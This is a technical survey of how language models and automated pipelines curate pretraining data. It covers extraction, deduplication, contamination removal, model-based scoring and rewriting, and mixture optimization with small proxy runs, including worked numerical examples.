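# Prospects for AI models curating their own pretraining data

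## What pretraining data curation involves, and what it would mean for a model to do it alone

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, its corpus. It picks up most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, case law and Python at this stage. Curation turns raw sources into that corpus by determining which documents go in, in what form, how many times and in what order. For years people made those choices by writing rules. Language models now make a good share of them, and whether they will eventually make them all is an open question.

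Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, puts the training data of recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 15 to 40 trillion tokens each. Much of that text comes from web pages, and the usual public source is Common Crawl, which has archived a sizable part of the web since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, describes a large fraction of the web as spam or bait for search engines. Some site owners now target AI developers with "tarpits", which feed crawlers page after page of nonsense from a simple word-chaining program. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested such pages against the learned quality filter of DCLM, a widely used open corpus. Tarpit pages that passed the language check got through the filter about as often as ordinary pages did.

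A training run uses a fixed number of tokens, and a page of casino spam uses up as many as a page of chemistry, so developers select which pages to include. Selecting badly can be worse than not selecting at all. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 18 million web pages through several cleaning pipelines and trained small models on each output. At 2.8 billion parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 0.280 across 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The filter rules behind three well-known corpora, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, gave 0.241, 0.279 and 0.301. C4 and FineWeb probably did no better than unfiltered text because their rules left only about 5 billion tokens, so a run of 56 billion had to repeat them eleven times, compared with three times for the unfiltered text. A developer with a hundred billion pages can filter more strictly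 without running short of text.

### The steps, and what makes the choice at each

Collection comes first, and people decide what to crawl, what to license and which existing datasets to reuse. Marin, the open project whose pipeline Held describes, began with 152 open datasets and a catalog of where each came from. Reflection, an AI company, began with 245 billion web pages for its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). No later step can recover a page that never enters the pool, and these losses can be large. The Russian search company Yandex looked up web pages that helped a model answer factual test questions, then checked whether those pages had reached its corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that 35% had, that Yandex's filters had removed another 24%, and that Yandex had never collected the remaining 41%.

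The next step is to extract the text from each web page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Minhas and Nigam (2026), in *Pulpie*, found that 70% of the blocks on a typical page hold menus, ads, sidebars and footers. Hand-written rules usually pick out the main text, using the page's structure and link density. Off-the-shelf parsers often mangle formulas and code, so Reflection wrote its own. Small models have begun to take over this step as their cost falls. Minhas and Nigam put the cost of cleaning a billion pages at $7,900 with their model and $159,000 with the leading one, for nearly the same quality.

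Deduplication removes copies. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step alone cut Reflection's data from 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Fuzzy deduplication also catches near-copies, and it cut Reflection's remaining text, excluding non-English text, from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* adds a pass that finds identical passages inside otherwise different documents. Algorithms do all of this, but people set the similarity threshold. Marin lost only about 8% of its tokens to deduplication, presumably because others had already deduplicated its sources.

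Curators next remove test questions and answers from the data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, and contamination is the presence of those questions or answers in the training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well from memory. Marin drops every document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark item, which removes 13.7 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of its pool. This matching is automatic, but people supply the list of benchmarks. Exact matching will miss a translated or paraphrased question. Curators also can't rely on labels, since Held warns that a file called "train" may contain another benchmark's test questions.

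Scoring estimates how useful each surviving document is. Older pipelines did this with further rules on length, symbols and repetition, which are crude. Yu and colleagues had a large model review pages that common rules drop, and it judged 31% to 65% of them worth keeping, depending on the rule. Reflection likewise found that one standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the mathematics, code and science web datasets in its final mixture. Now a small classifier usually does the scoring, trained on labels from a large model that follows instructions written by people. At Reflection, a strong language model working from a human-written prompt labeled several hundred thousand documents as keep or drop. The classifier learned from those labels and then scored the English web text. Filter rules and classifiers together cut the 53 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion.

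In rewriting, a language model produces new text from existing documents. Yandex turns a statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 into a guide's remark to tourists on a riverboat and into a question with its answer, so that the training data contains the fact in several forms. Models generated 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens that Su, Kong and colleagues released in *Nemotron-CC*. People choose which documents the model rewrites and in what styles.

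Mixing sets the share of training that goes to each kind of data. Beam got about 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and technical material and 5% web text in other languages. Training went through the code 2.3 times on average but did not get through all of the multilingual text even once. People usually choose these shares after looking at small trial runs. Marin went further. It sorted its documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, trained just over a thousand small models on different blends of the 200 resulting buckets, and used a regression to estimate the best weights.

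People order the data mostly by dividing training into stages, which they plan in advance. Yandex first trained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, then used two stages to increase the amount of text the model could process at once, and finally trained it on reasoning and on records of models using tools.

### Bits per byte and proxy runs

Many of these choices are based on a metric, often bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (text it did not train on). Lower is better. Each token in the text contributes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit and a probability of 1/32 contributes 5. Bits per byte is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

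Suppose a model splits the 8-byte text "the cats" into the tokens "the" and " cats" and gives them probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32. Its loss is 3 + 5 = 8 bits, or 1.0 bits per byte. A second model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 has a loss of 2 + 4 = 6 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that four leading open models score about 0.2 bits per byte on private code and 0.4 on research papers.

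A proxy run is a small training run used to predict how a data choice would affect a large one. Reflection trained a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token) before training its full-size model, which has 23 billion. For each change, it calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to predict text equally well. It treated differences under 5% as noise, and it found little signal in models below half a billion active parameters. Many published experiments on automated curation use models smaller than that.

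### Five degrees of automation

A curator is whatever makes the choices about the data, whether a person, a rule, a classifier or a language model. Curators differ in how much they leave to people.

1. Hand-written rules. C4's rules include a check that a line ends in closing punctuation and a list of blocked words.
2. A trained classifier whose examples people chose. DCLM's learned what good text looks like from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a set of instructions with answers, with ordinary web text as the contrast.
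3. A language model following a specification, which is a description in ordinary language of what counts as useful training text. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, handed a model raw HTML and a specification, and the model either wrote out clean text or discarded the page.
4. An agent that writes and revises the curation policy to raise a score that people set. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, running code and choosing its next step from the results, and a curation policy is a runnable procedure that maps a pool of documents to a training set. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had agents write selection code and graded each attempt with ten-minute proxy runs.
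5. A system that also sets the score, the sources and the budget. The nearest thing is *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), in which one model proposes programs and a second learns to predict their output, with no human text at all. It is a small proof of concept, and researchers designed the reward that steers the first model, so it falls short of this degree.

It makes more sense to grade each step of a pipeline than a whole company, because the steps are rarely all at the same degree. At Reflection, people picked the sources, a fingerprint rule removed the copies, and the scoring was close to degree 3 because the classifier's labels came from a language model with written instructions. Marin's regression doesn't fit the scale well, because a machine picks 200 weights but a regression isn't an agent.

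Discussions of models curating their own data also tend to conflate three claims: that the scorer is learned, that an agent writes the policy, and that nobody outside the loop sets the goal. ReScraper, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that replaces both the extraction rules and the filters, clearly meets only the first. Yu and colleagues describe it as "AI4AI", but people chose its three teacher models, wrote the cleaning rules for one of them, and set the score above which a page due for deletion is rewritten instead.

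In Curation-Bench, the test bed of *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents write the curation policy themselves. The agent inspects a pool of candidate data, writes a selection script, sees how well the resulting model performs and revises the script. It cannot change the model, the training recipe or the evaluation. The agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) has more freedom because it writes its own principles for what data to gather and picks which earlier model to build on. However, that work concerns post-training, the later stage that shapes a pretrained model's skills and behavior, and the agent still doesn't choose its benchmarks or budget.

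It would be a much bigger change if nobody outside the loop set the goal, because the goal determines what a search finds. Yandex ranked models by their loss (a measure closely related to bits per byte) on documents held out from the training corpus, then by average benchmark score, and the agreement between the two rankings was only 42%. It rose to 94% when the held-out text was a selected set of code, but Yandex had picked that code for its agreement with programming benchmarks, which explains part of the improvement. An agent told to lower the loss on held-out pages would probably build a different corpus from one told to raise benchmark scores, and whoever chooses between those instructions is still curating. A practical test for any claim of full autonomy is whether the system chooses its own benchmarks, sources and compute budget or is given them.

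By that test, as of December 2026, degree 3 works at the scale of a real corpus. Liang trained a chain of small, fast models to imitate the language-model curator and used it to build the 17.1-trillion-token Atlantic-CC. The chain matches the curator on 94.6% of keep-or-drop decisions, though the largest model in the published tests of the method had 2.9 billion parameters. Degree 4 exists in small experiments. The agents of Meng and colleagues searched with a 125-million-parameter proxy, and the largest model trained on what they found had 1.3 billion parameters. There seems to be no publicly documented pretraining run at degree 5. An undisclosed one could exist, because the largest closed developers publish little about their data, and an outsider would have trouble telling a degree 4 pipeline from one that had started to choose its own targets.

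## Having a model judge and rewrite web pages

Generative Curation with LLMs (GC-LLM), the method behind Liang's Atlantic-CC, is the most complete case so far of a language model curating from a written specification. Ordinary pipelines extract the text before scoring it, so if the parser drops a table or scrambles a formula, the classifier scores the damaged version. GC-LLM uses one model to extract and score the text directly from the HTML.

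Suppose the page is a forum thread about a leaking boiler. Its HTML contains a menu, two ads, twelve posts, a signature under each post and a list of related threads. The model receives all of this along with the specification. If the specification is for practical explanations without navigation or ads, the model should keep the page and write out only the posts. Older rules could easily lose this thread, because people on forums write short lines and often skip the final full stop, which C4's rules require.

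Liang ran GC-LLM and two existing pipelines on the same pool of Common Crawl pages. GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. The first ratio is high mostly because DCLM's filters are strict. NVIDIA says such filters remove up to 90% of content, and by these ratios Nemotron-CC already gets about ten times as many tokens as DCLM from this pool. The comparison with Nemotron-CC is therefore more informative for anyone choosing a pipeline now.

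More tokens help only if models learn from them. Liang trained models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their bits per byte on two evaluation suites. The models trained on GC-LLM's text did better than both baselines, by up to 12.9%, though all of these models are small. A 12.9% improvement would lower a score of 0.50 bits per byte to about 0.44.

### What it costs a large model to read the web

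Running a large model over every page is too expensive. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the costs of several model-written datasets. For one of them, a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 1.1 million tokens per hour on an H100, a data-center GPU. At that speed, writing 17.1 trillion tokens, the size of Atlantic-CC, would take about 15 million GPU-hours, which is two months on 10,000 GPUs, or $30 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same comparison produced 33.1 million tokens per hour, which would cut the cost to about $1 million.

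Both estimates are too low, because they count only the text that ends up in the corpus. The curator also has to read menus, scripts and all the pages it discards. At four bytes per token, the 10 petabytes of Common Crawl come to about 2.5 quadrillion tokens, roughly 150 times the size of Atlantic-CC. Reading a token takes much less compute than writing one, because a GPU can process a whole page at once but has to write one token at a time. Even if reading took a twentieth of the compute, the 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 100 million GPU-hours, or over $200 million. Deduplicating first would cut this total a lot, but probably not by enough.

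Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative Data Refinement* that curation would, at worst, add about a third of the compute of a full training run on the same data. Training runs each text forward through the network and then backward, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. A curator as large as the model being trained needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the total. The developer can spread the added compute over several runs by reusing the cleaned data.

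Liang avoided this cost with distillation, which means training small models to imitate a large one. The resulting chain, or cascade, usually runs from the cheapest model to the most expensive, so that each one sees only the pages that the earlier ones let through. Liang's has three parts:

- FastText, a very light classifier that averages numerical representations of words and word fragments and runs on ordinary processors.
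- A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 26 million parameters.
- A BERT model with 68 million parameters. BERT models read text in both directions and are built to label text, where a chatbot's model is built to write it.

Compute per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. The two transformers together have 94 million parameters, about 1/750 as many as a 70-billion-parameter model, so they could process 17.1 trillion tokens in about 20,000 GPU-hours even if every page went through both. Models also label text faster than they write it on the same hardware. The page-cleaning model of Minhas and Nigam is a third of the size of the leading extractor but costs a twentieth as much to run, partly because it labels every block of a page in a single pass.

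The cascade and the language model agree on whether to keep or discard 94.6% of pages. But if the language model discards 80% of pages, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 80% of the time. The 5.4% disagreement amounts to 54 million of every billion pages, and these are more likely to be unusual pages than a random sample. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the two produce the same text from the pages they both keep.

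Still, the cascade's data was better than the language model's. It lowered the best bits per byte that Liang observed by a further 5.3% to 9.1% on the two larger models. This is probably because the cascade takes little enough compute to run on many more pages, so the models trained on more distinct text and repeated less of it. The cascade is a copy of the language model, so it would be odd if it judged pages better. If the amount of distinct text is the reason, it probably also accounts for some of GC-LLM's advantage over DCLM.

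### Scoring text by its effect on learning

A specification records what people believe useful training text looks like. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid relying on such beliefs. Their scorer, a 50-million-parameter model built at Google DeepMind, learns which text is useful only from how training on it affects another model, without being shown examples of good and bad pages.

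Its training has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an ordinary language model trains on a batch of texts, and the scorer sets how much each text counts. If φ(x) is the score of text x, the weight of that text is:

w(x) = exp(φ(x)) / (the sum of exp(φ(x′)) over every text x′ in the batch)

The weights in a batch always add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The language model, with parameters θ, then updates itself using the weighted gradient:

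g = Σ w(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ)

Here ℓ(x; θ) is the model's loss on text x, and the gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Ordinary training uses the same formula with equal weights.

The outer loop tests the updated model on held-out text and adjusts the scorer. If η stands for the scorer's parameters, θ_T(η) for the language model after T steps of training under that scorer, and L for its loss on the held-out text D_test, the objective is:

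η* = argmin over η of E[ L(θ_T(η); D_test) ]

The best scorer is the one whose weights leave the model with the lowest expected loss on the held-out text. To improve the scorer, Calian and colleagues trace the held-out loss backward through two of the language model's updates to work out how a small change in each scorer parameter would have changed that loss. This takes a lot of memory and compute. Training a scorer with eight language models of 400 million parameters each took 58.4% of the compute needed to train one model of 1 billion parameters.

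After training, the scorer ranks texts and the pipeline drops the lowest. The best share to drop was larger for less filtered data. It was 10% for C4, 50% for a less filtered version of C4, and 75% for the Pile, which combines many sources and is the least filtered of the three. On the less filtered datasets, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the same performance with up to 46.6% less compute, counting the compute for scoring but not for training the scorer. At that maximum saving, a developer would recover the compute used to train the scorer by the second training run. Across the three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures, results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons. The gains on C4 were small, presumably because hand-written rules had already removed most of what the scorer would have removed.

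The scorer's low scores mostly went to text that a person would also call bad: wrong character encodings, errors from scanned pages, long lists of numbers, and private security keys. It also gave low scores to English in all capitals and to text in other languages. Calian and colleagues took both the training text and the held-out text from the Pile, which is more than 97% English. A page in Swahili does little to help a model predict English, which would explain the low scores for other languages. In a fine-tuning experiment where the held-out text was conversations that people had selected, the scorer gave higher scores to forums and podcasts instead.

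A developer who wants more Swahili can add a sentence to GC-LLM's specification, but with DataRater they have to change the held-out text and retrain the scorer. DataRater also has no written standard that a colleague could read and object to, though it can pick up useful features that nobody thought to write down. Calian and colleagues got better results from scoring each text separately than from weighting whole sources, which is closer to how Held describes Marin learning its mixture.

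Neither approach measures quality in the everyday sense. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores web pages with ten FastText classifiers and defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, a proxy for benchmark performance.

### Rewriting a page

A filter can only keep or discard a page that combines a good explanation with somebody's phone number. A model that rewrites the page can remove the number and keep the explanation. Jiang and colleagues define the task as producing, for each text x, a text y that meets some criterion, written h(y) = 1, while keeping the distance Δ(x, y) as small as possible. The criterion might be that y contains no personal information. In their experiments, they prompt a language model to rewrite the text instead of searching for the closest y that meets the criterion, so the change is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

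They tested it on more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal information, such as driver's license numbers. The prompted model, Gemini Pro 1.5, rewrote 99% of the personal details, while a commercial detection service caught 53%. Smaller models found nearly as many details but changed more harmless text. Fine-tuning one of them, Gemini Flash 8B, on 10,000 examples made it outperform the larger model, which suggests that a cheap model can do this work once it has been trained for it.

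To test whether models could still learn from the cleaned text, Jiang and colleagues made up 10,000 companies, each with a public chief executive and a secret successor, and fine-tuned models on the descriptions. The model that saw the raw text answered 32% of the questions about public facts and 26% of those about secrets. The model that saw the rewritten text answered 25% and 0%, and the one that saw text in which the detection service had blanked out every name answered none of either. Rewriting therefore kept the model from learning the secrets, but it also lowered the score on public facts by about a fifth.

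They also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive 4chan board. Average toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a standard scale, and the text stayed about as varied as the original. Conversations that the same model invented from a prompt overlapped with each other about three times as much as the rewritten ones did. Starting from real text seems to preserve variety, at least within one round of rewriting.

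All the evidence so far comes from fine-tuning and data measurements. For pretraining, the best evidence comes from Niklaus and colleagues, who generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web pages for general training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) had used two common styles, clear Wikipedia-style prose and conversational questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues tested twelve styles. In each test, they had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite good web pages, then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The table gives some of the average scores across 12 benchmarks, out of 100.

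| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM web pages, no rewriting | 13.77 |
| Passages of extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| List of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Math problem with a solution | 15.31 |

The source pages averaged only 11.82 without rewriting. A Wikipedia-style paraphrase improved on that but fell short of DCLM's pages, while tutorials, question lists, tables and math problems beat both. Niklaus and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the gain comes from making training text look like tests, and their detailed results fit this. With the strongest rewriting model, tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. In all four new formats, models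 trained only on rewritten text also did worse than models trained on the mixture. For tutorials, the scores were 12.32 and 14.30.

A larger rewriting model did not help much. With the math prompt, a 27-billion-parameter model gave 14.76, below the 1-billion-parameter model's 15.31. The best results came from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had trained on rewriting tasks. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison of rewriting models while training models of up to 6.2 billion parameters and found much the same, though commercial models are much larger.

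Rewriting also made it possible to use pages that a filter would have discarded. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten low-scoring ones raised the average from 11.82 to 12.99, so some pages that classifiers reject contain useful material that is poorly presented.

### Altered facts

A model that rewrites pages to remove personal information can also alter harmless text. Jiang and colleagues included harmless numbers in their test that resembled personal ones, such as scientific measurements with the same digits as an ID number. The rewriting had a precision of 0.80, so one in five of the numbers it changed was harmless. If the test contained as many harmless numbers as personal ones, the model altered about a quarter of the harmless ones. The rate should be lower on ordinary pages, where fewer harmless numbers look personal, but a web corpus contains so many measurements that even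 a low rate could alter many of them.

Benchmark scores will not reliably reveal this kind of damage. Niklaus and colleagues read 1,000 math problems by SmolLM2 and 1,000 by Qwen 3, a model of the same size from Alibaba. All of Qwen's had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. SmolLM2's data still trained the better model. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts by Qwen opened in exactly the same way. A developer who looked only at the average score would have chosen the text with more incomplete solutions. That choice may have been right, but the score would not have shown whether the answers were correct.

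A more direct check is to compare each rewritten page with its source. A script can flag any number, name or date that appears only in the new text, and it takes little enough compute to run on every page. It will miss a sentence whose meaning has been reversed, so people or a second model also need to compare a sample of pages in full. In code, the usual sign of a bad rewrite is a program that no longer works. Jiang and colleagues found cases where the model had replaced a variable name with a placeholder, an error that automatic code checkers can often catch. Reflection checks data for a later stage of training more thoroughly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Its pipeline checks new text against published answers, runs code, uses models as judges and compares repeated solutions. It then accepts the text, sends it back for a limited number of repairs, or drops it.

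A cascade that only labels parts of a page avoids much of this problem because it cannot make up a date, though it can still delete a fact or separate a claim from its caveat.

### Lost topics and dialects

A curator can remove an entire dialect with almost no effect on the averages. If half a percent of pages are in Nigerian Pidgin and a cascade wrongly discards them all, its agreement with the language model falls by at most half a percentage point, and bits per byte on standard English text would barely change. Calian and colleagues warn that a scorer can amplify any bias in its held-out text, and the low scores for other languages in the Pile show how easily that could happen.

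Rewriting can remove a dialect even from the pages that are kept. A standard English tutorial based on a Pidgin forum may keep all the facts but lose the Pidgin. Niklaus and colleagues tested only on standard English benchmarks, which would not measure this loss. The loss could grow if later models train on earlier models' rewrites.

A developer can look for gaps between the raw pool and the corpus by computing the share of pages kept for each language, region and topic, and can measure bits per byte separately on held-out text from each group. These checks work only if the software that sorts pages into groups can recognize those groups, and a language detector may well label Pidgin as bad English. People who know the dialect therefore need to read a sample of the discarded pages.

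### An ambiguous specification

An instruction to keep educational text is ambiguous for a thread in which two strangers argue about tax law and one of them is a tax lawyer. The model may keep one such thread and discard the next. Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem when their prompt for removing secrets from code made the model too cautious. The model replaced safe placeholder strings with new placeholders, which had no benefit and risked breaking the code.

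The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, average scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31 across prompts with the same rewriting model, while going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters changed the average by about half a point. These prompts were for rewriting, and filtering might be less sensitive to wording, but it would be reasonable to spend more time testing the prompt than looking for a larger model.

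Ambiguous instructions lead to inconsistent decisions. To find the ambiguities, a developer can run the same few thousand pages through the model with the instructions reworded, or through two different models, and read the pages where the decision changes. Recorded reasons also help reveal ambiguity. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool for post-training data, records a reason for every sample it rejects in an append-only log. If many rejections share the same vague reason, the instructions probably contain a vague line.

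These checks have to happen before distillation. The small models in a cascade return a label without a reason, and they learn the language model's inconsistent decisions along with its good ones. Correcting the specification afterward requires relabeling the examples and retraining the cascade, so steering curation with a few sentences of English becomes much less convenient when the corpus has to be large.

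## Learning the data mixture and its order from small training runs

After a curator has cleaned and scored the pages, the next step is to decide how much of each kind of text the model will read. A developer could train the full model on many different blends and keep the best, but each trial would take as much compute as training the final model. Developers usually train many tiny models on different blends instead, fit a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the blend, and use it to find the blend with the highest predicted score. Marin does this publicly with a pipeline called Datakit, and Held gives enough numbers to follow most of the process.

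### From 152 datasets to 200 buckets

The 152 datasets for Marin's latest large run held 25.25 trillion tokens, of which about 23.1 trillion remained after deduplication and the removal of benchmark questions.

Datakit sorts the remaining documents into Marin's 200 buckets by topic and quality. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the subjects are similar, assigns each document one of the 40 topics. A separate scorer, trained on labeled examples, assigns one of the five quality bands. The team set the cutoffs between bands separately for prose, code and mathematics, presumably because shared cutoffs would put most code in lower bands than most prose.

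A mixture is then a list of 200 weights, one for each bucket. Text in a low band can stay in the corpus with a small weight, and Held argues that some of it should, because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

Marin used a regression on its thousand or so proxy runs to guide the mixture weights for its large run. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. The pool holds more text than that, so training on any bucket several times means leaving out documents from the others.

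### The search as an optimization

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in full a procedure of this kind that they developed at the Allen Institute for AI for the Olmo 3 models. Let p be a mixture, where p_j is the share of bucket j.

1. Draw K different mixtures and train a small proxy model on each.
2. Measure each proxy's bits per byte on the correct answers to n benchmark tasks.
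3. For each task i, fit the formula f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i · p), where A_i holds one coefficient per bucket. A negative coefficient means that more of that bucket lowers the loss.
4. Choose the p that minimizes

(1/n) Σ f_i(p) + λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

subject to Σ p_j = 1, p_j ≥ 0 and p_j ≤ k · N_j / R.

Here p₀ is the natural mix, in which each bucket's share is proportional to its size, and KL measures how far p is from p₀. N_j is the number of tokens in bucket j, R is the length of the large run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of times the developer will let the model train on the same bucket.

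Here is an example with three buckets, in which every number is invented. A developer has 9 trillion tokens of web text, 0.8 trillion of code and 0.2 trillion of science, and plans a run of 10 trillion tokens with k = 4. The developer uses two benchmarks, and the proxy runs give these formulas, where "code" and "science" stand for the shares of those buckets:

programming = 0.3 + exp(−2.5 × code − 1 × science)

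questions = 0.3 + exp(1.5 × code − 3 × science)

Science text lowers the loss on both benchmarks, while code lowers it on programming and raises it on questions. The table lists the predicted bits per byte for four mixtures.

| Invented mixture (web / code / science, %) | Programming | Questions | Plain average | Passes through the science text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2, the natural mix | 1.10 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1 |
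| 0 / 15 / 85, best with no cap on passes | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 42.5 |
| 75 / 17 / 8, best with at most four passes | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 4 |
| 60 / 32 / 8, best with four passes if programming counts double | 0.71 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 4 |

Without the cap, the formula recommends a corpus that is 85% science, and the model would read the same 0.2 trillion tokens more than 42 times. No sensible set of proxies would include a blend close to that, so the predicted 0.50 is very unreliable. The cap rules out this blend, and the KL term handles milder cases of the same problem by pulling the answer back toward the natural mix. With λ = 0.05, the best share of code in the third row falls from 17% to 15%.

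Chen and colleagues tested whether that pull helps. 1-billion-parameter models trained on the mixture with λ = 0.05 did better than models trained on the exact minimum of the fitted formula, even though the minimum had the best predicted score. They also found that the cap should be applied in step 4. Limiting the proxies to mixtures that respect the cap gave a worse result, probably because the formula was then fitted to a less varied set of mixtures.

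### How many proxies, and how small

Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m buckets. For 200 buckets that is 603, well below the thousand or so that Marin ran. Chen and colleagues' own proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each proxy used about 1/1,100 of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter, 100-billion-token models it was meant to predict. At that size, 603 proxies use about half the compute of one such model.

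The number of runs also affects which formula looks best. One published formula fitted best with 25 runs, a method based on decision trees needed more than 118, and the exponential formula above did best from about 75 runs on. This may be why earlier papers each recommended a different formula. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses existing statistical methods for designing experiments on blends to reach a good mixture with fewer proxies.

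Data sources also change while a team is working. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of changes that ended with 64 buckets. Repeating the whole search after each round took 832 proxy runs. Freezing the ratios among unchanged buckets and searching only over the rest took 216 runs and kept 95% of the improvement.

A language model can replace some of this training. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model reads samples from each source and estimates how useful they would be. Reading the required 2.1 million tokens takes about 1/200 of the compute of one of the paper's training runs. This approach is closer to how GC-LLM judges pages and has the same weakness, because the estimate depends on a model's judgment of what is useful.

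### How well small runs predict large ones

The method assumes that a blend that does well in a tiny model will do well in a large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *DataDecide*, training 1,050 models across 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They measured how often two corpora ranked in the same order at a smaller size as at 1 billion parameters.

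Models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so they got about 60 wrong, compared with 150 for random guessing. Many of the errors are presumably between corpora of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one matters little. Eight methods that fit a curve through several model sizes and extrapolate did no better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

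The 80% is an average over ten benchmarks, and the results varied widely among them. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the compute. On SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, they predicted poorly at every size. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' scores were useless when answers were marked right or wrong, but predicted about 80% of pairs correctly when Magnusson and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. When models with 1 billion parameters were retrained on the same corpus with different random seeds, their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so a developer can't separate two corpora that differ by one point with a single run of each.

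Chen and colleagues got similar results for mixtures. Their rankings of mixtures with 30-million-parameter proxies had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the rankings from 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies. But Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since Reflection was looking for improvements of a few percent in a model with 23 billion active parameters, while Chen and colleagues were ranking mixtures that differed a lot.

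In both studies the large model had 1 billion parameters. Marin's has 535 billion, of which 23 billion are active, and nobody has trained a second model of that size on a different mixture to see whether it would have been better. Hall reports that an earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of the loss the team had predicted. That is good evidence that Marin can predict how one recipe scales, but little evidence about whether a different recipe would have been better.

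Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments at a still larger scale. Poolside, which builds coding models, trained about 60 proxies, each with about half a billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, on mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. That is well below three runs per group, but Poolside sampled only mixtures close to one its staff had designed by hand. It then compared the optimized mixture with the hand-made one at 3 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion training tokens.

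Scores rose by 43% on one programming benchmark and 41% on a set of school math problems, both of which the search had targeted. They also rose by 16% to 39% on four benchmarks the search had not used. At least two of these four are programming tests and another is a set of math problems, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the gains generalize. ARC Challenge fell by 6.8%, and three commonsense benchmarks fell by about 1% each.

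### Scarce text and repeated passes

Proxies go wrong most predictably when a valuable bucket is small. In the invented example, science gets 8% of a 10-trillion-token run, which is 0.8 trillion tokens, or four passes through the 200-billion-token bucket. A 10-billion-token proxy with the same 8% trains on only 0.8 billion tokens of science and never repeats a page. It therefore measures the value of fresh science text, although three of the large model's four passes are repeats.

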